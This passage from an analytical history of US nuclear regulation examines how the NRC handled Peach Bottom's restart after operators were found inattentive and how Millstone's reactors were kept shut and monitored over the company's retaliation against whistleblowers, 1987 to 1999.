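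The staff also tested the new crews on a simulator. In January 1988 all the crews met the standard in eight areas, including communication, operators' sense of responsibility and the shift manager's leadership. In August and September some crews had deficiencies in using procedures and carrying out the emergency plan, and the company promised more training. These tests were probably the staff's best evidence, because the staff could watch people work together under pressure. But the crews knew an examiner was watching them, while the trouble at Peach Bottom had mostly happened on quiet nights when they were unobserved.

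The staff concluded that the company's actions on culture were "appropriate to address the root cause," but said they would monitor over time whether the culture had changed.

Many of the operators stayed. The NRC considered revoking their licenses but decided against it because they had gone through retraining, most had admitted responsibility instead of blaming management, and their technical knowledge was worth keeping. The NRC staff also thought managers bore much of the blame for the climate that let the inattention spread. The Los Angeles Times reported that 24 of the plant's 39 control room operators at the time of the restart vote had been there at the shutdown. The company had also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

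### Who should watch the managers

The company had responded to the NRC's criticism by adding people to check on its managers, and Pate thought it had added far too many. In the letter that Austin passed on, Pate listed quality control inspectors on every shift, a "Management Assistance Staff," a larger role for quality assurance, a manager to track commitments, and outside experts for two oversight committees. The company had also made new arrangements to assess whether all this oversight was effective.

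Pate accepted that some of these measures were necessary. But he objected that all of them together would suggest to employees that top management had no faith in its new line managers, who had direct authority over the work. Peach Bottom's basic problem was that supervisors didn't hold anyone to account, and they might do so even less if they saw others taking over that job. Pate found it ironic that the crisis had grown out of a similar measure, the use of General Electric engineers, whom the operators had strongly resented.

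The example supports the other side at least as well. The engineers may have provoked the operators, but they also told the NRC what was happening, while the line managers who knew had kept it to themselves.

The NRC's case for independent checks began with that failure. The order had faulted quality assurance as well as the chain of command, and the staff's main complaint about the first plan was that the company couldn't find its own problems. In their evaluation, the staff approved of having quality assurance report directly to the executive vice president, where it should be free of "undue cost and schedule pressures" and able to get faults corrected. A plant manager has to keep the reactor running and also report reasons to stop it, so it is useful to have someone else whose only job is to report those reasons.

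In the end the company relied on both line managers and separate oversight bodies. It said that the April 1988 plan followed Pate's advice to minimize measures that bypassed line managers. Six of the ten points in its new quality policy made line managers responsible for the quality of their own work. Once the new crews had finished training and shown they were proficient, inspectors stopped watching every shift and made random checks instead. But the company kept a Nuclear Review Board, with three outside consultants among its nine members, and a committee of directors to oversee nuclear operations. The NRC staff accepted these arrangements and noted that the directors' committee went beyond what the rules required.

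This was a reasonable compromise, because Pate's worry applies mostly to inspectors who do a supervisor's job for him, and much less to a committee that reads reports and questions managers a few times a year. But these checks were all the company's own, whereas at Millstone the NRC would insist on an outside monitor.

### Pennsylvania asks for a hearing

In January 1988 Governor Robert Casey of Pennsylvania petitioned the NRC for public hearings, because the state wanted a more formal test of the company's management than a staff review. A formal hearing would have let the state present evidence and question the company's witnesses before a board of judges. The Commission concluded that such hearings were discretionary and unnecessary, as the NRC told a correspondent who had written in support of the state. The plant's neighbors therefore had no right to a hearing before it restarted, although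 a company could demand one when the NRC halted its plant.

On January 22, Pennsylvania also requested a hearing on the license amendment that the company's new organization chart required. People affected by a license amendment can request one. The state also opposed a finding that the change involved "no significant hazards," which would let the amendment take effect before any hearing. The NRC issued the amendment in June. In August the state filed seven contentions, the specific claims it wanted a licensing board to decide. It then agreed with the company to postpone the formal reply until November 7 while they tried to settle.

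The NRC held public meetings, including three near the plant in May 1988. About 40 people spoke, and roughly half of them favored restart or expressed confidence in the new managers. Several asked for formal hearings, and one said the NRC was too cozy with the industry to regulate it. The NRC staff replied that they had kept the plant shut for over a year and taken enforcement action against the company and its employees. That is a fair answer to a charge of leniency, but it doesn't address the state's concern that the regulator and the company were settling between themselves whether the managers had changed, and that nobody else could test the evidence.

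### The vote and the restarts

Before any vote, the company had to assess its own readiness. The NRC regarded this as an early test of whether the company could now find its own problems. McNeill submitted Philadelphia Electric Company's *Report on the Restart Review Panel's Assessment of Readiness for Restart* (1988) on October 12. In February 1989 an NRC team carried out a broad inspection of the plant. According to an NRC memo, the commissioners asked to hear the inspection results, any unfinished restart items, the staff's recommendation and the views of the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety.

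Commissioner James Curtiss visited Peach Bottom on March 27. According to notes of his visit, filed with Stello's paper on penalties, the leader of the February inspection and the resident inspectors saw no significant impediment to restart. They also told him that changing attitudes at every level of the organization would still take time. They worried that the company might become "tunnel visioned" and give the operators so much attention that other programs suffered.

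Curtiss worried that four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months, barely long enough to get both reactors running. The company had told the commissioners in 1987 that shift managers would stay for three to five years. The planned moves were a serious weakness because the shift managers were the most important change in the control room, and the NRC staff had reviewed and accepted the qualifications of these six people. The company replied that it was training replacements and that some of them were at least as good.

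The NRC had also told the company to reduce its maintenance backlog, which the company then found was larger than it had thought. The GAO found that the company had cut the backlog significantly by March 1989.

The commissioners voted on April 17, 1989. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1989) records a vote of 3 to 0 to let the staff permit restart once the company had met the remaining conditions. Curtiss was traveling, and Kenneth Rogers recused himself because he had been a director of the parent company of one of Peach Bottom's co-owners. The commissioners told the staff to watch closely whether the company kept its promises, and to keep talking with Pennsylvania and Maryland about unresolved concerns. Lando Zech, the chairman, said that the operators "must never again betray the special trust" of the public.

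After the vote, Unit 2 restarted first, that spring, and raised its power in stages over several months. A special team of NRC restart staff was at the plant from April 2 to May 6, according to the NRC's *Combined Inspection 50-277/89-15; 50-278/89-15* (1989). Unit 3 had been through a long outage to replace piping and needed the extra licensed operators. The NRC sent another team to check its readiness from November 13 to 17, according to the NRC's *Combined Inspection 50-277/89-82; 50-278/89-82* (1990). Unit 3 restarted near the end of the year, more than two and a half years after Stello's order had taken it off line.

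## How the Millstone outages became a halt over the treatment of whistleblowers, to October 1996

In the autumn of 1989, an engineer at Millstone Unit 1 concluded that one of the reactor's emergency cooling systems would not work as designed. The NRC later found that a manager had put off dealing with the problem and then punished the engineer for his analysis. By October 1996, such retaliation was one of the NRC's reasons for keeping all three Millstone reactors shut.

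Northeast Utilities, a New England power company that ran Millstone through its subsidiary Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, stopped each reactor itself, for refueling or because of faulty equipment. No single order shut the station for its culture. The NRC then added a series of conditions for restarting the reactors, but it didn't make the treatment of employees a formal condition until almost a year after the first reactor stopped.

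### The engineer who found a cooling system inoperable

The system, feedwater coolant injection, supplies water to the reactor core at high pressure in an emergency. According to the NRC's *NRC Staff Proposes to Fine Northeast Nuclear Energy Company $220,000* (1994), the company noticed a possible fault in it in June 1989 and assigned the engineer to carry out a modification that October. By about October 30 he had concluded that the system was inoperable. The company declared it inoperable and told the NRC on November 17, about five months after it first suspected a problem.

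Thomas Martin, the NRC's regional administrator, wrote that the engineering manager had neglected the problem because it could lower the company's next SALP scores. The NRC's own grading had given the manager a reason not to resolve doubts about an emergency system. The engineer was on loan from headquarters and had reason to expect a permanent job at Unit 1. The NRC concluded that the manager passed him over for the job in retaliation. In July 1994, nearly five years after the events, the NRC staff proposed fines of $120,000 for the delay and $100,000 for the retaliation.

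The company had already denied the retaliation in a response that it later released with the names removed (Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, 1994). The company said that the manager had only asked "probing questions" about the analysis, and that other engineers dismissed the same abruptness as personal style. The interviewer, who was not directly involved in the dispute over the cooling system, ranked another of the four candidates first and thought the engineer wanted bigger projects than the job offered. The company described the case as "shades of gray" and argued that the law required proof of an intent to retaliate.

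Some of this is persuasive, since managers have to be able to question an analysis, and an engineer who has raised a safety problem can still lose a job competition fairly. But the company conceded an "obvious connection" between the engineer's work on the cooling system and its view of him as a candidate. It also said that job performance at a nuclear site can't be separated from raising safety issues. If so, a manager who resents a finding can nearly always present the resentment as a judgment of someone's work.

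The NRC's investigators had interviewed about 30 witnesses. The company wrote its denial without having seen their full report, and relied partly on how it expected its own witnesses to testify. The NRC read the denial and still proposed the fine. This makes retaliation the likelier explanation, though the motive is much harder to establish than the five-month delay.

### George Galatis and the spent fuel pool

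Time's March 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*, made famous the case of George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast. Galatis found a different problem in March 1992 while ordering a part for the cooling system of Unit 1's spent fuel pool. The pool stored used fuel under 40 feet of water, and the system had to carry away the heat. Galatis needed to know how much heat that was, but the plant's safety report had no calculation for how the plant was actually operating.

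In the report's normal case, workers moved a third of the reactor's fuel into the pool after 150 hours of cooling in the reactor. In its abnormal case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours. Workers at Unit 1 routinely moved the whole core, sometimes starting only 65 hours after shutdown. Time estimated that these shortcuts saved Northeast about two weeks of outage at each refueling. At $500,000 a day for replacement power, that comes to about $7 million each time.

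Galatis described the problem in a memo in June 1992. For 18 months his supervisors denied that it existed. Two consulting firms agreed with Galatis. Northeast then brought in a retired NRC official, Jim Partlow, who at first questioned Galatis's motives but ended up suggesting that the company reward him. Northeast reported the matter to the NRC in October 1993.

In April 1994 Galatis went to the NRC himself. He told Time that the company retaliated in subtle ways, by marking down his performance evaluation, sending his personnel file to its lawyers and offering to move him out of the nuclear group. George Betancourt, a colleague who had supported him, said that a vice president, Eric DeBarba, told him to start "thinking 'company'" two days before Betancourt was due to meet NRC investigators. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment of Galatis. He called the dispute "legitimate professional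 differences of opinion" and thought Galatis's calculations were too conservative, since the pool had never boiled and staff would have plenty of time to respond if it began to heat up.

In July 1995 the company applied for a license amendment that would make unloading the whole core a normal event. Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC in August to reject the amendment and suspend Unit 1's license for 60 days. The NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant on November 8 and granted the amendment the next day, according to *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996). Galatis lost the petition, but the company's application included cooling improvements he had wanted for three years, which made up much of the repair he had asked for.

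The NRC took until May 1999 to decide that he had been roughly half right about the violation. In its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), the NRC found that Northeast had unloaded fuel too early in most refuelings between 1974 and 1991, in "careless disregard" of the rules. But it found nothing wrong with moving the whole core, a practice that the NRC encouraged and that the company had told NRC staff about in 1988.

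The pool never exceeded its temperature limit, although the fuel often gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove. Operators removed the rest with the reactor's shutdown cooling system, without a written procedure for using it that way. Galatis had found a real and long-running violation, but the danger was smaller than Time's readers would have thought.

### What the NRC knew and tolerated

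The petition also led the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, to ask how the practice had gone on for 20 years. Shirley Jackson, who had become the NRC's chairman in July 1995, summarized the findings for Senator Joseph Lieberman that November. Regional staff knew that Unit 1 was unloading its whole core but said they hadn't realized that this departed from the normal case in the safety report. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to hide anything.

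The full report, *NRC Failure to Adequately Regulate*, came out on December 21. According to the report, which Connecticut congressman Sam Gejdenson quoted in a letter to the NRC, the resident inspectors had received no guidance or briefings specific to Millstone. They often assumed that Unit 1 could unload its whole core because they had seen other plants do it. Leo Norton, the acting Inspector General, told Time, "The agency completely failed." He was most troubled that officials up to the head of the reactor office had known about the unloading and seen nothing wrong with it.

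Judging by the 1999 decision, the inspectors' assumption about moving the whole core was more or less correct, but they missed the timing of the moves. The operators' logs recorded when the fuel moved, and Galatis found the entries in October 1995 by asking for the microfiche in the company's document room. An inspector who had compared those logs with the safety report could have found the violation years earlier.

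The NRC had also granted Millstone 15 waivers of its rules since 1990, more than any other station had received, according to Time. Norton objected to having rules that the agency would "ignore or wink at." Jackson cut back the waivers in November 1995 but said they had never endangered the public. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the NRC in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) of giving in to the industry for nearly two decades. At Millstone, the evidence points more to poor training and a lack of curiosity than to collusion.

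In December 1995 the NRC set up the Millstone Independent Review Group to examine how Northeast and the agency had handled ten years of employee concerns. According to the NRC's *NRC Issues Report on Millstone Allegations; Requires Third-Party Oversight of Employee Concerns* (1996), the group concluded that NRC staff had tended to see allegations as a burden that took time from more important work, had reacted too weakly to claims of retaliation, and had no good way of judging whether workers at a plant felt free to speak. In Galatis's case, an NRC investigator had discussed his charges with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called inadvertent.

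Reviewers outside the NRC came to similar conclusions. A 1997 GAO review of the NRC's handling of problem plants concluded that the agency had let safety problems persist partly because it relied heavily on operators' promises to make changes. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature had created the year before, said the NRC must share responsibility with the company for letting the conditions at Millstone go on for years. These failings help explain why the NRC acted so late, though they don't weaken the case against Northeast. They also meant that in 1996 the NRC had only just learned how to examine the workplace it was judging.

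### From three outages to a halt

Callan gave the commissioners the official chronology in 1998. The table sets out what each event did to the company's freedom to restart.

| Date | Event | Effect on restart |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 1995 | Northeast shuts Unit 1 for a planned refueling | No special bar |
| December 13, 1995 | NRC sends a 50.54(f) letter on Unit 1 | Northeast must answer before restarting Unit 1 |
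| January 1996 | NRC puts all three units in Category 2 of the watch list | No bar; Category 2 plants may run |
| February 20, 1996 | Northeast shuts Unit 2 over valves in its emergency cooling system | Northeast must correct the fault |
| March 7, 1996 | NRC sends a 50.54(f) letter on design problems | Northeast must report its corrections before restart |
| March 30, 1996 | Northeast shuts Unit 3 over containment isolation valves | Northeast must correct the fault |
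| April 4, 1996 | NRC sends another 50.54(f) letter on design problems | Northeast must report its corrections before restart |
| June 1996 | NRC moves all three units to Category 3 | The commissioners must authorize any restart |
| August 14, 1996 | NRC issues the order on design | Outside engineers must verify the company's corrections |
| October 24, 1996 | NRC issues the order on employees | Northeast must have a plan for employee concerns and an approved outside monitor |

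Unit 1 was already down when the Inspector General presented his preliminary findings at a public meeting on December 5. The NRC sent its letter eight days later, while the reactor was still down, which was convenient for the agency. According to Time, the company assigned 100 engineers to review the whole plant, and they found more than 5,000 items to deal with before Unit 1 could run again.

The concern then widened from one fuel pool to whether any of the three reactors matched the documents on which the NRC had licensed them. When Northeast analyzed why Unit 1's safety report was inaccurate, it found that Units 2 and 3 might have the same weakness. An NRC team inspected those two units in March and May and found that Northeast had failed to control design changes, keep the safety reports accurate and run an adequate program for correcting faults. Unit 3 shut down during this period because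 the isolation valves for a pump in its backup feedwater system didn't meet NRC requirements.

The NRC's December letter was the first legal bar on a restart, and it applied only to Unit 1. Until June, Northeast could in principle have restarted its reactors by fixing the faults and answering the letters, but after that it also needed the commissioners to vote for a restart.

According to the review group, the unhealthy work environment and the seriousness of the allegations that had proved true contributed to the January listing. The NRC had not yet told the company that it must change how it treated employees before it could run a reactor.

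### The two orders of 1996

The August order concerned the plant's design. The NRC had concluded that Northeast's own quality assurance program was ineffective, so it would not accept the company's word that it had found and fixed everything. Northeast agreed to hire independent engineers whose qualifications the NRC would approve (*NRC Issues Order Requiring Independent Assessment of Millstone Corrective Actions*, 1996). The engineers would choose systems by their importance to safety and examine them in depth, going back to the original license. If the company's corrections held up in this sample, the NRC would have more reason to trust the rest. The engineers had to send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that Northeast couldn't soften them first.

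In October the NRC applied much the same method to the company's treatment of employees who raised safety concerns. Its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) gave Northeast 60 days to submit and begin carrying out a plan for handling such concerns and protecting the employees who raised them. The company had 30 days to propose an outside organization to oversee the plan. No one in that organization could have been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. It would have free access to the site, investigate complaints of harassment when necessary, survey employees and report at least quarterly to the NRC and the company together.

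The NRC also specified that if a worker brought the monitor a safety concern, the monitor should encourage the worker to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. The monitor would forward the concern to the NRC only if the worker refused both. This kept the monitor from permanently replacing the company's own channels, the sort of problem Pate had worried about at Peach Bottom.

Frank Miraglia, the NRC official who signed the order, explained in his covering letter that he was going beyond fines because Northeast's handling of employees' concerns was still ineffective after repeated citations and penalties. Between May 1993 and June 1996 the NRC had proposed three fines of $100,000 each for retaliation. Each was about what Northeast spent on five hours of replacement power during a Unit 1 outage. Barring three reactors from restarting was a much larger penalty, although the NRC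 presented it as a safety measure.

The order formally required the company to submit the plan and "begin to implement" it, with a safety-conscious work environment as the goal. The company didn't have to prove that the environment had already changed. But the monitoring would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC, and the commissioners still had to approve any restart under Category 3. The order made the treatment of whistleblowers a condition of restart. Most of the pressure on the company came from the commissioners' power to refuse a restart if they thought the company wasn't carrying out the plan.

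### The argument from fear to safety

At Peach Bottom, Stello had used what operators and managers did to argue what the NRC could expect of them. Miraglia had to defend more steps of reasoning, because punishing a whistleblower doesn't directly affect a reactor.

Miraglia began with the finding that the company had mistreated employees who raised safety concerns. Because so many faults were then coming to light at all three units, he wrote, "it appears that some employees have been reluctant to identify safety issues." He noted that both the NRC and the company relied on defense in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. Continued reluctance to speak up, he wrote, "can erode the safety-consciousness of the work-place" and so affect safety. He didn't explain the connection to defense in depth, but presumably he meant that employees who report faults are one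 of the layers.

Much of his evidence came from the company itself. An internal task group reported in August 1991 that employees and managers lacked mutual respect and trust. An outside evaluator hired by Northeast found in May 1995 that attitudes from the 1980s still made it harder to identify problems. In January 1996 another internal team found that managers "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns" and generally couldn't admit when they were wrong. The team added that the company had never carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated way.

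The NRC's review group agreed with all of this and wrote that "None of the findings of this team are new." Northeast had found its own problems several times and had not fixed them, whereas Philadelphia Electric had needed outsiders to find the problems at Peach Bottom. Northeast's record gave the NRC good reason to doubt any promise that the next internal program would work.

Miraglia also cited the review group's findings that the NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone and that employees believed the company didn't properly discipline managers who retaliated. The number of allegations is ambiguous by itself, but Time reported that an NRC study found safety and harassment allegations at Northeast were three times the industry average. The managers may have faced discipline that nobody heard about, but the employees' belief matters for this argument because employees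 decide whether to speak up based on what they think will happen to them.

### How far the evidence supports it

The evidence that Northeast retaliated is strong overall, even though the company contested individual cases. In June 1996 the NRC proposed a fine over the treatment of a contractor's radiation protection technician (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, 1996). It relied on a Labor Department judge's findings, which Northeast disputed and the Secretary of Labor was still reviewing. In 1999 the NRC found that the company had retaliated against three employees in 1993 and 1995. Any one of these findings might be mistaken about a manager's motives, but a series of them, together with the company's own studies, is hard to explain away.

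The best evidence that the retaliation silenced other people comes from a case that Miraglia didn't mention by name. Paul Blanch, a supervisor at Northeast, had reported that some instruments in the reactor protection system could fail as they slowly lost oil. The NRC's *NRC Staff Proposes to Fine Northeast Nuclear Energy Company $100,000* (1993) describes how managers then harassed him, including by trying to insert criticisms of him into an internal audit. Other workers told NRC investigators that, because of what had happened to Blanch, they would not raise safety concerns with their managers. According to an internal company document from 1996, which Time obtained, 38% of employees didn't trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

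Miraglia's own inference, that so many faults meant employees were reluctant to report problems, is weaker. Many of the faults were mismatches between the plant and its design documents, which employees may not have noticed. At Unit 1, 100 engineers found thousands of items when they were told to look. The operators didn't hide the early unloading of fuel either, since they wrote the times in their logs.

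He also treated both the many allegations and the many unreported faults as evidence against the company. The two are compatible, because some workers may go to the NRC while others keep quiet. But it is hard to say what number of allegations would have counted in Northeast's favor.

The two best-known engineers both spoke up. Galatis raised his concerns for years, and the engineer at Unit 1 reached and reported his conclusion about the cooling system within weeks of getting the assignment. The harm in their cases came from managers who delayed or argued after hearing about a problem. The review group likewise found that management often identified problems but failed to correct them. Managers' failure to act on what they heard was at least as much of a problem at Millstone as employees' fear of telling them. The two are connected, since people who see a colleague ignored for years may well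 stop reporting problems.

The remaining question is whether silence or inaction led to physical danger. The review group wrote that the vast majority of the concerns raised at Millstone had "little safety significance," though many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality assurance and a few proved significant for safety. The 1989 case is the clearest example of real danger. The engineer concluded that the system couldn't be relied on if the reactor lost its coolant while the plant had also lost outside power, the kind of emergency such systems exist for. The fuel pool is a weaker example because nothing overheated.

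Poor management could also explain both the neglected design records and the mistreatment of employees, without the mistreatment having caused the neglect. A company team reported in July 1996 that Millstone had declined because of weak leadership and low standards, and Connecticut's advisory council blamed cost cutting and arrogant management. In the order, Miraglia didn't compare Millstone with plants where people spoke freely, or trace any particular fault to an employee who had kept quiet about it. His wording, with its "appears" and "can," was about as strong as his evidence allowed.

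If poor management caused both the design faults and the treatment of employees, a program for employee concerns wouldn't by itself fix the plant's design. But the NRC had dealt with design separately in August. How managers treated employees would still be evidence about whether they could run a reactor safely, even if that treatment had caused none of the faults.

The NRC could keep the reactors shut without proving the stronger claim. Because they were already idle, Miraglia only had to show why the NRC couldn't yet rely on the company, not claim an immediate danger as Stello had at Peach Bottom. Jackson told Time that the NRC was essentially an auditing agency, with four inspectors for every three plants, and admitted, "We can miss things." Such an agency depends on plant workers to report problems to it, or at least to their managers. The NRC had good evidence that many workers at Millstone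 didn't feel free to do so, and that managers often did too little when workers did report problems.

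## How Millstone's work environment was tested before restart, 1996 to 1999

The October 1996 order required a plan and an outside monitor but didn't specify how to judge whether the workplace had changed. The company, the monitor and the NRC staff worked that out over the next year and a half. Their goal was a safety-conscious work environment, where employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and see them dealt with.

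### Rebuilding trust

Bruce Kenyon took charge of Northeast's nuclear business in September 1996, a month before the order. At the NRC's May 1 *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998), he told the commissioners that most organizations have some reservoir of trust between employees and managers, but Millstone's was "largely gone."

By then all but one of the officers were new, as were about 85% of the directors, the next level down. Kenyon had also borrowed managers from other utilities. PECO Energy, formerly Philadelphia Electric, was to lead the recovery of Unit 3, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The company had restarted Peach Bottom seven years earlier.

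Kenyon also hired Paul Blanch as a consultant. Blanch was the supervisor whom managers had harassed for reporting faulty instruments. Kenyon let volunteers design the new employee concerns program, which received and investigated concerns outside line management. Many of the volunteers had bad experiences when they raised concerns themselves. Letting them design the program was sensible, because other employees were likely to judge it by how it treated people like these volunteers.

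The volunteers finished their report in January 1997, and the company sent the NRC a plan based on it the same month. The company matched the plan's more than 130 tasks to the root causes named in the order, much as Philadelphia Electric had done in its second plan. Callan, the NRC's Executive Director, described the company's new program for handling employees' concerns in a paper for the commissioners in April 1998. An interviewer recorded the employee's concern and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, the staff classified the concern and proposed a way to resolve it, and an investigator then decided whether it was justified. The new program had about 25 people, some 15 of them contractors, compared with three or four working full time on the old one.

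The company also set up an Employee Concerns Oversight Panel, made up of Millstone employees, to check on the program. The panel surveyed about 300 workers every quarter, reported to Kenyon and had to approve any restart.

The program started badly. In July 1997 the monitor reported that the program's staff weren't following their own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in the program.

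### Choosing a monitor and keeping it independent

In December 1996, Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the monitor. The NRC approved the firm conditionally on April 7, 1997 and formally that August. Between those dates, the NRC staff read the team members' résumés, interviewed each member by telephone, and had both companies certify under oath that Little Harbor and its people were financially independent of Northeast. One member had coordinated the employee concerns program at a Texas nuclear plant, and another was a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal and discrimination.

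Northeast paid Little Harbor, so the firm might go easy on its client in the hope of more work. To prevent this, the contract barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast facility for 12 months after the order ended, according to Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. Little Harbor also presented its findings to the company and the NRC together, at nine public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998, which made it hard to soften a critical finding in private. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC) observed these meetings too.

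The NRC staff planned to rely "substantially" on Little Harbor's findings and to use their own limited resources to check samples of Little Harbor's and the company's work (Callan, 1997, *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station*). This saved effort, but it meant a flaw in Little Harbor's methods could easily carry over into the NRC's conclusions.

An NRC team that visited in December 1997 and January 1998 found that Little Harbor, the monitor, had not yet evaluated the employees' oversight panel and had not formally tracked how the company responded to its recommendations. Its first quarterly report only referred readers to slides and documents from the public meetings. Little Harbor corrected these faults. By April 1998, when it judged the company ready for restart, it had made 111 recommendations. It had fully accepted the company's response to only 43 of them. It had accepted 24 others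 but wanted to keep watching, was still evaluating 40, and was waiting for answers on the last four.

### The four criteria

In May 1997 Little Harbor had complained that the company's plan didn't define success or say how to measure it. The company then wrote four criteria for restart:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Management is effective at evaluating, prioritizing and resolving employees' issues.
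3. The employee concerns program deals effectively with issues that employees couldn't get resolved elsewhere in the company.
4. Line managers are effective at finding, investigating and fixing areas where the safety-conscious work environment is under strain or missing.

Little Harbor had its own list of 12 attributes it believed a strong safety culture usually has, which the NRC had approved as part of the firm's oversight plan. Little Harbor assigned each attribute to one of the company's criteria and graded everything by color. Red meant a significant weakness and green meant world class, with three grades of yellow between them. An attribute graded red or "yellow minus" was not good enough for restart.

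Little Harbor based the grades on interviews, its own investigations of incidents, and reviews of the company's programs. Because the grading required judgment, another firm might have graded the same evidence differently. On April 7, 1998, Little Harbor reported that the company's performance on all four criteria was acceptable for restart.

### What the interviews and surveys could show

Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It chose people from every work group and, apart from some volunteers, interviewed different people the second time. In February all 298 said they would report a problem that could affect the plant's safe operation, and 98% were willing to take a concern to the NRC.

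But everyone interviewed in the summer of 1997 had also said they would report such a problem, so this question couldn't show whether anything had improved. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 1996 company document, according to which 38% of employees didn't trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. The discrepancy may arise partly because threats to safe operation are the easiest problems to raise, and few people would tell an interviewer that they would keep quiet about one.

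Little Harbor learned more by asking whether pressure to restart affected people's willingness to raise safety issues. More people said yes in February than the summer before. The interviewers followed up with some of them and found no case of a manager saying that raising a concern would delay the restart. John Griffin, the deputy team leader, attributed the answers to "water cooler discussions" among colleagues. Even if no manager said this, workers can learn from colleagues that a concern would be unwelcome.

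The company ran its own survey, in which employees rated their supervisors and managers from 1 to 8. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997, when 2,597 people responded. Managers who scored poorly had to follow an improvement plan, and Kenyon removed many of the bottom 10% from their posts, so the survey gave employees some power over their bosses. But nearly all of the improvement came before the summer of 1997, when managers at the plant retaliated against two contractors. An average across hundreds of supervisors can rise while a few still punish people, and a few may be enough to frighten the rest of the workforce.

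### Reading the caseload

The NRC staff also looked at how many complaints people made and where they took them. Callan's April 1998 paper gives the figures and the outcomes known by then.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received by the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Substantiated | 14 | 10 |
| Still open | 21 | 24 |
| Concerns received by the company | 96 | 199 |
| Substantiated | 53 | 109 |

Millstone's 74 allegations in 1997 were the most from any nuclear plant site in the country. In its October 1996 order, the NRC had treated an average of 42 a year as evidence against the company. The NRC staff later concluded that the high number was not by itself a sign of a poor work environment, because managers were urging people to speak up and other plants in recovery had continued to produce many allegations.

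They gave more weight to employees taking far more concerns to the company than to the NRC. This comparison is more informative than either number alone. Concerns raised inside the company doubled in a year while allegations to the NRC hardly changed, as one would expect if workers were becoming more willing to go to their own managers first. But the standards Callan lists from the staff's assessment plan don't include a target for either number, so it is unclear what result would have counted as failure.

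Another measure became less useful during the test. The company kept a list of "focus areas," groups where people were unable or unwilling to raise or resolve issues. The list shrank from 33 groups in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. The NRC staff noticed that the company had added no new groups, although its specialists were still helping troubled ones. The company explained that it no longer listed a group if it had caught the trouble early. The staff accepted this but warned that the count might no longer be a useful measure. A week later David Amerine, the vice president responsible for the work environment, presented the falling count to the commissioners as a sign of progress, though he said some groups had recently joined the list.

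Amerine also told them that fewer people were asking for confidentiality when they raised a concern, which he took to mean that fear of retaliation had subsided. But six of the 20 concerns received in April were anonymous, and the anonymous share was growing. He thought that people who didn't sign cared less about getting an answer. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, replied, "Statistics can be read many ways." Fear is at least as natural an explanation for not signing.

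His figures for the employee concerns program had a similar weakness. In June 1997, 50% to 60% of those surveyed were willing to use the program, and by spring 1998 more than 90% said they would use it again. But nearly everyone in the later survey had already used the program, so the two groups weren't comparable. The later figure is still good evidence that the program treated its users well. Little Harbor got a similar result, 88%, from the users it contacted.

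The NRC's evaluation team checked the program more directly by reading 18 of its case files. It found that the investigators had been unbiased, had protected people's identities and had supported their conclusions, although they had closed one case too early. In two cases the team confirmed that the company had made the promised correction. The sample was small and couldn't include concerns that people had never raised. But the files recorded how the company had handled actual complaints, which is better evidence than employees' predictions of what they would do if they had one.

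### The dismissals in the valve program

In July and August 1997, less than a year after the order and while Little Harbor was already monitoring the site, the company took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves (valves opened and closed by an electric motor). It later concluded that their dismissal had been retaliatory and reinstated them. The company also disciplined current and former training staff in July, which led to further allegations of discrimination. Little Harbor investigated both episodes itself and made its findings public at meetings with the company and the NRC.

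The company responded by forming an Executive Review Board, which finalized its charter in December 1997. The board reviewed every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal, including those of contractors, before it took effect. It considered whether the action might be retaliation and whether it might discourage others from speaking up. This was better than investigating a dismissal afterward, when colleagues had already drawn their own conclusions.

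The NRC staff even counted the company's handling of such incidents in its favor. Callan wrote in April 1998 that the incidents showed "management willingness to admit to mistakes" and to act promptly on the causes.

There is a good case for this reading. In January 1996 the company's own team had found that managers generally couldn't admit when they were wrong, and now managers had publicly reversed a decision. Any workplace with thousands of people will have some unfair dismissals, so a regulator needs to know what the company does about them. An actual dismissal also tests managers much harder than a survey does.

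On the other hand, Northeast had three idle reactors and needed a good report from the monitor investigating the case. Its managers would have had strong reasons to take the two contractors back even if they privately resented them. The reversal showed that senior managers understood what the NRC expected, but it was weaker evidence of what they would do once the reactors were running and Little Harbor had left.

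The staff's approach could also have made the test too easy to pass, if the company got credit both for having no incidents and for handling an incident well. But the company could still get bad marks. In November 1997 Little Harbor reported that the company was slow to deal with managers it already knew to be a problem, and that its supervisor training taught too little about retaliation. The NRC staff agreed that less progress was apparent on the work environment than on the employee concerns program. The company didn't set up a formal organization for the work environment, with clear responsibilities, until early December.

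### One person's case and a whole workplace

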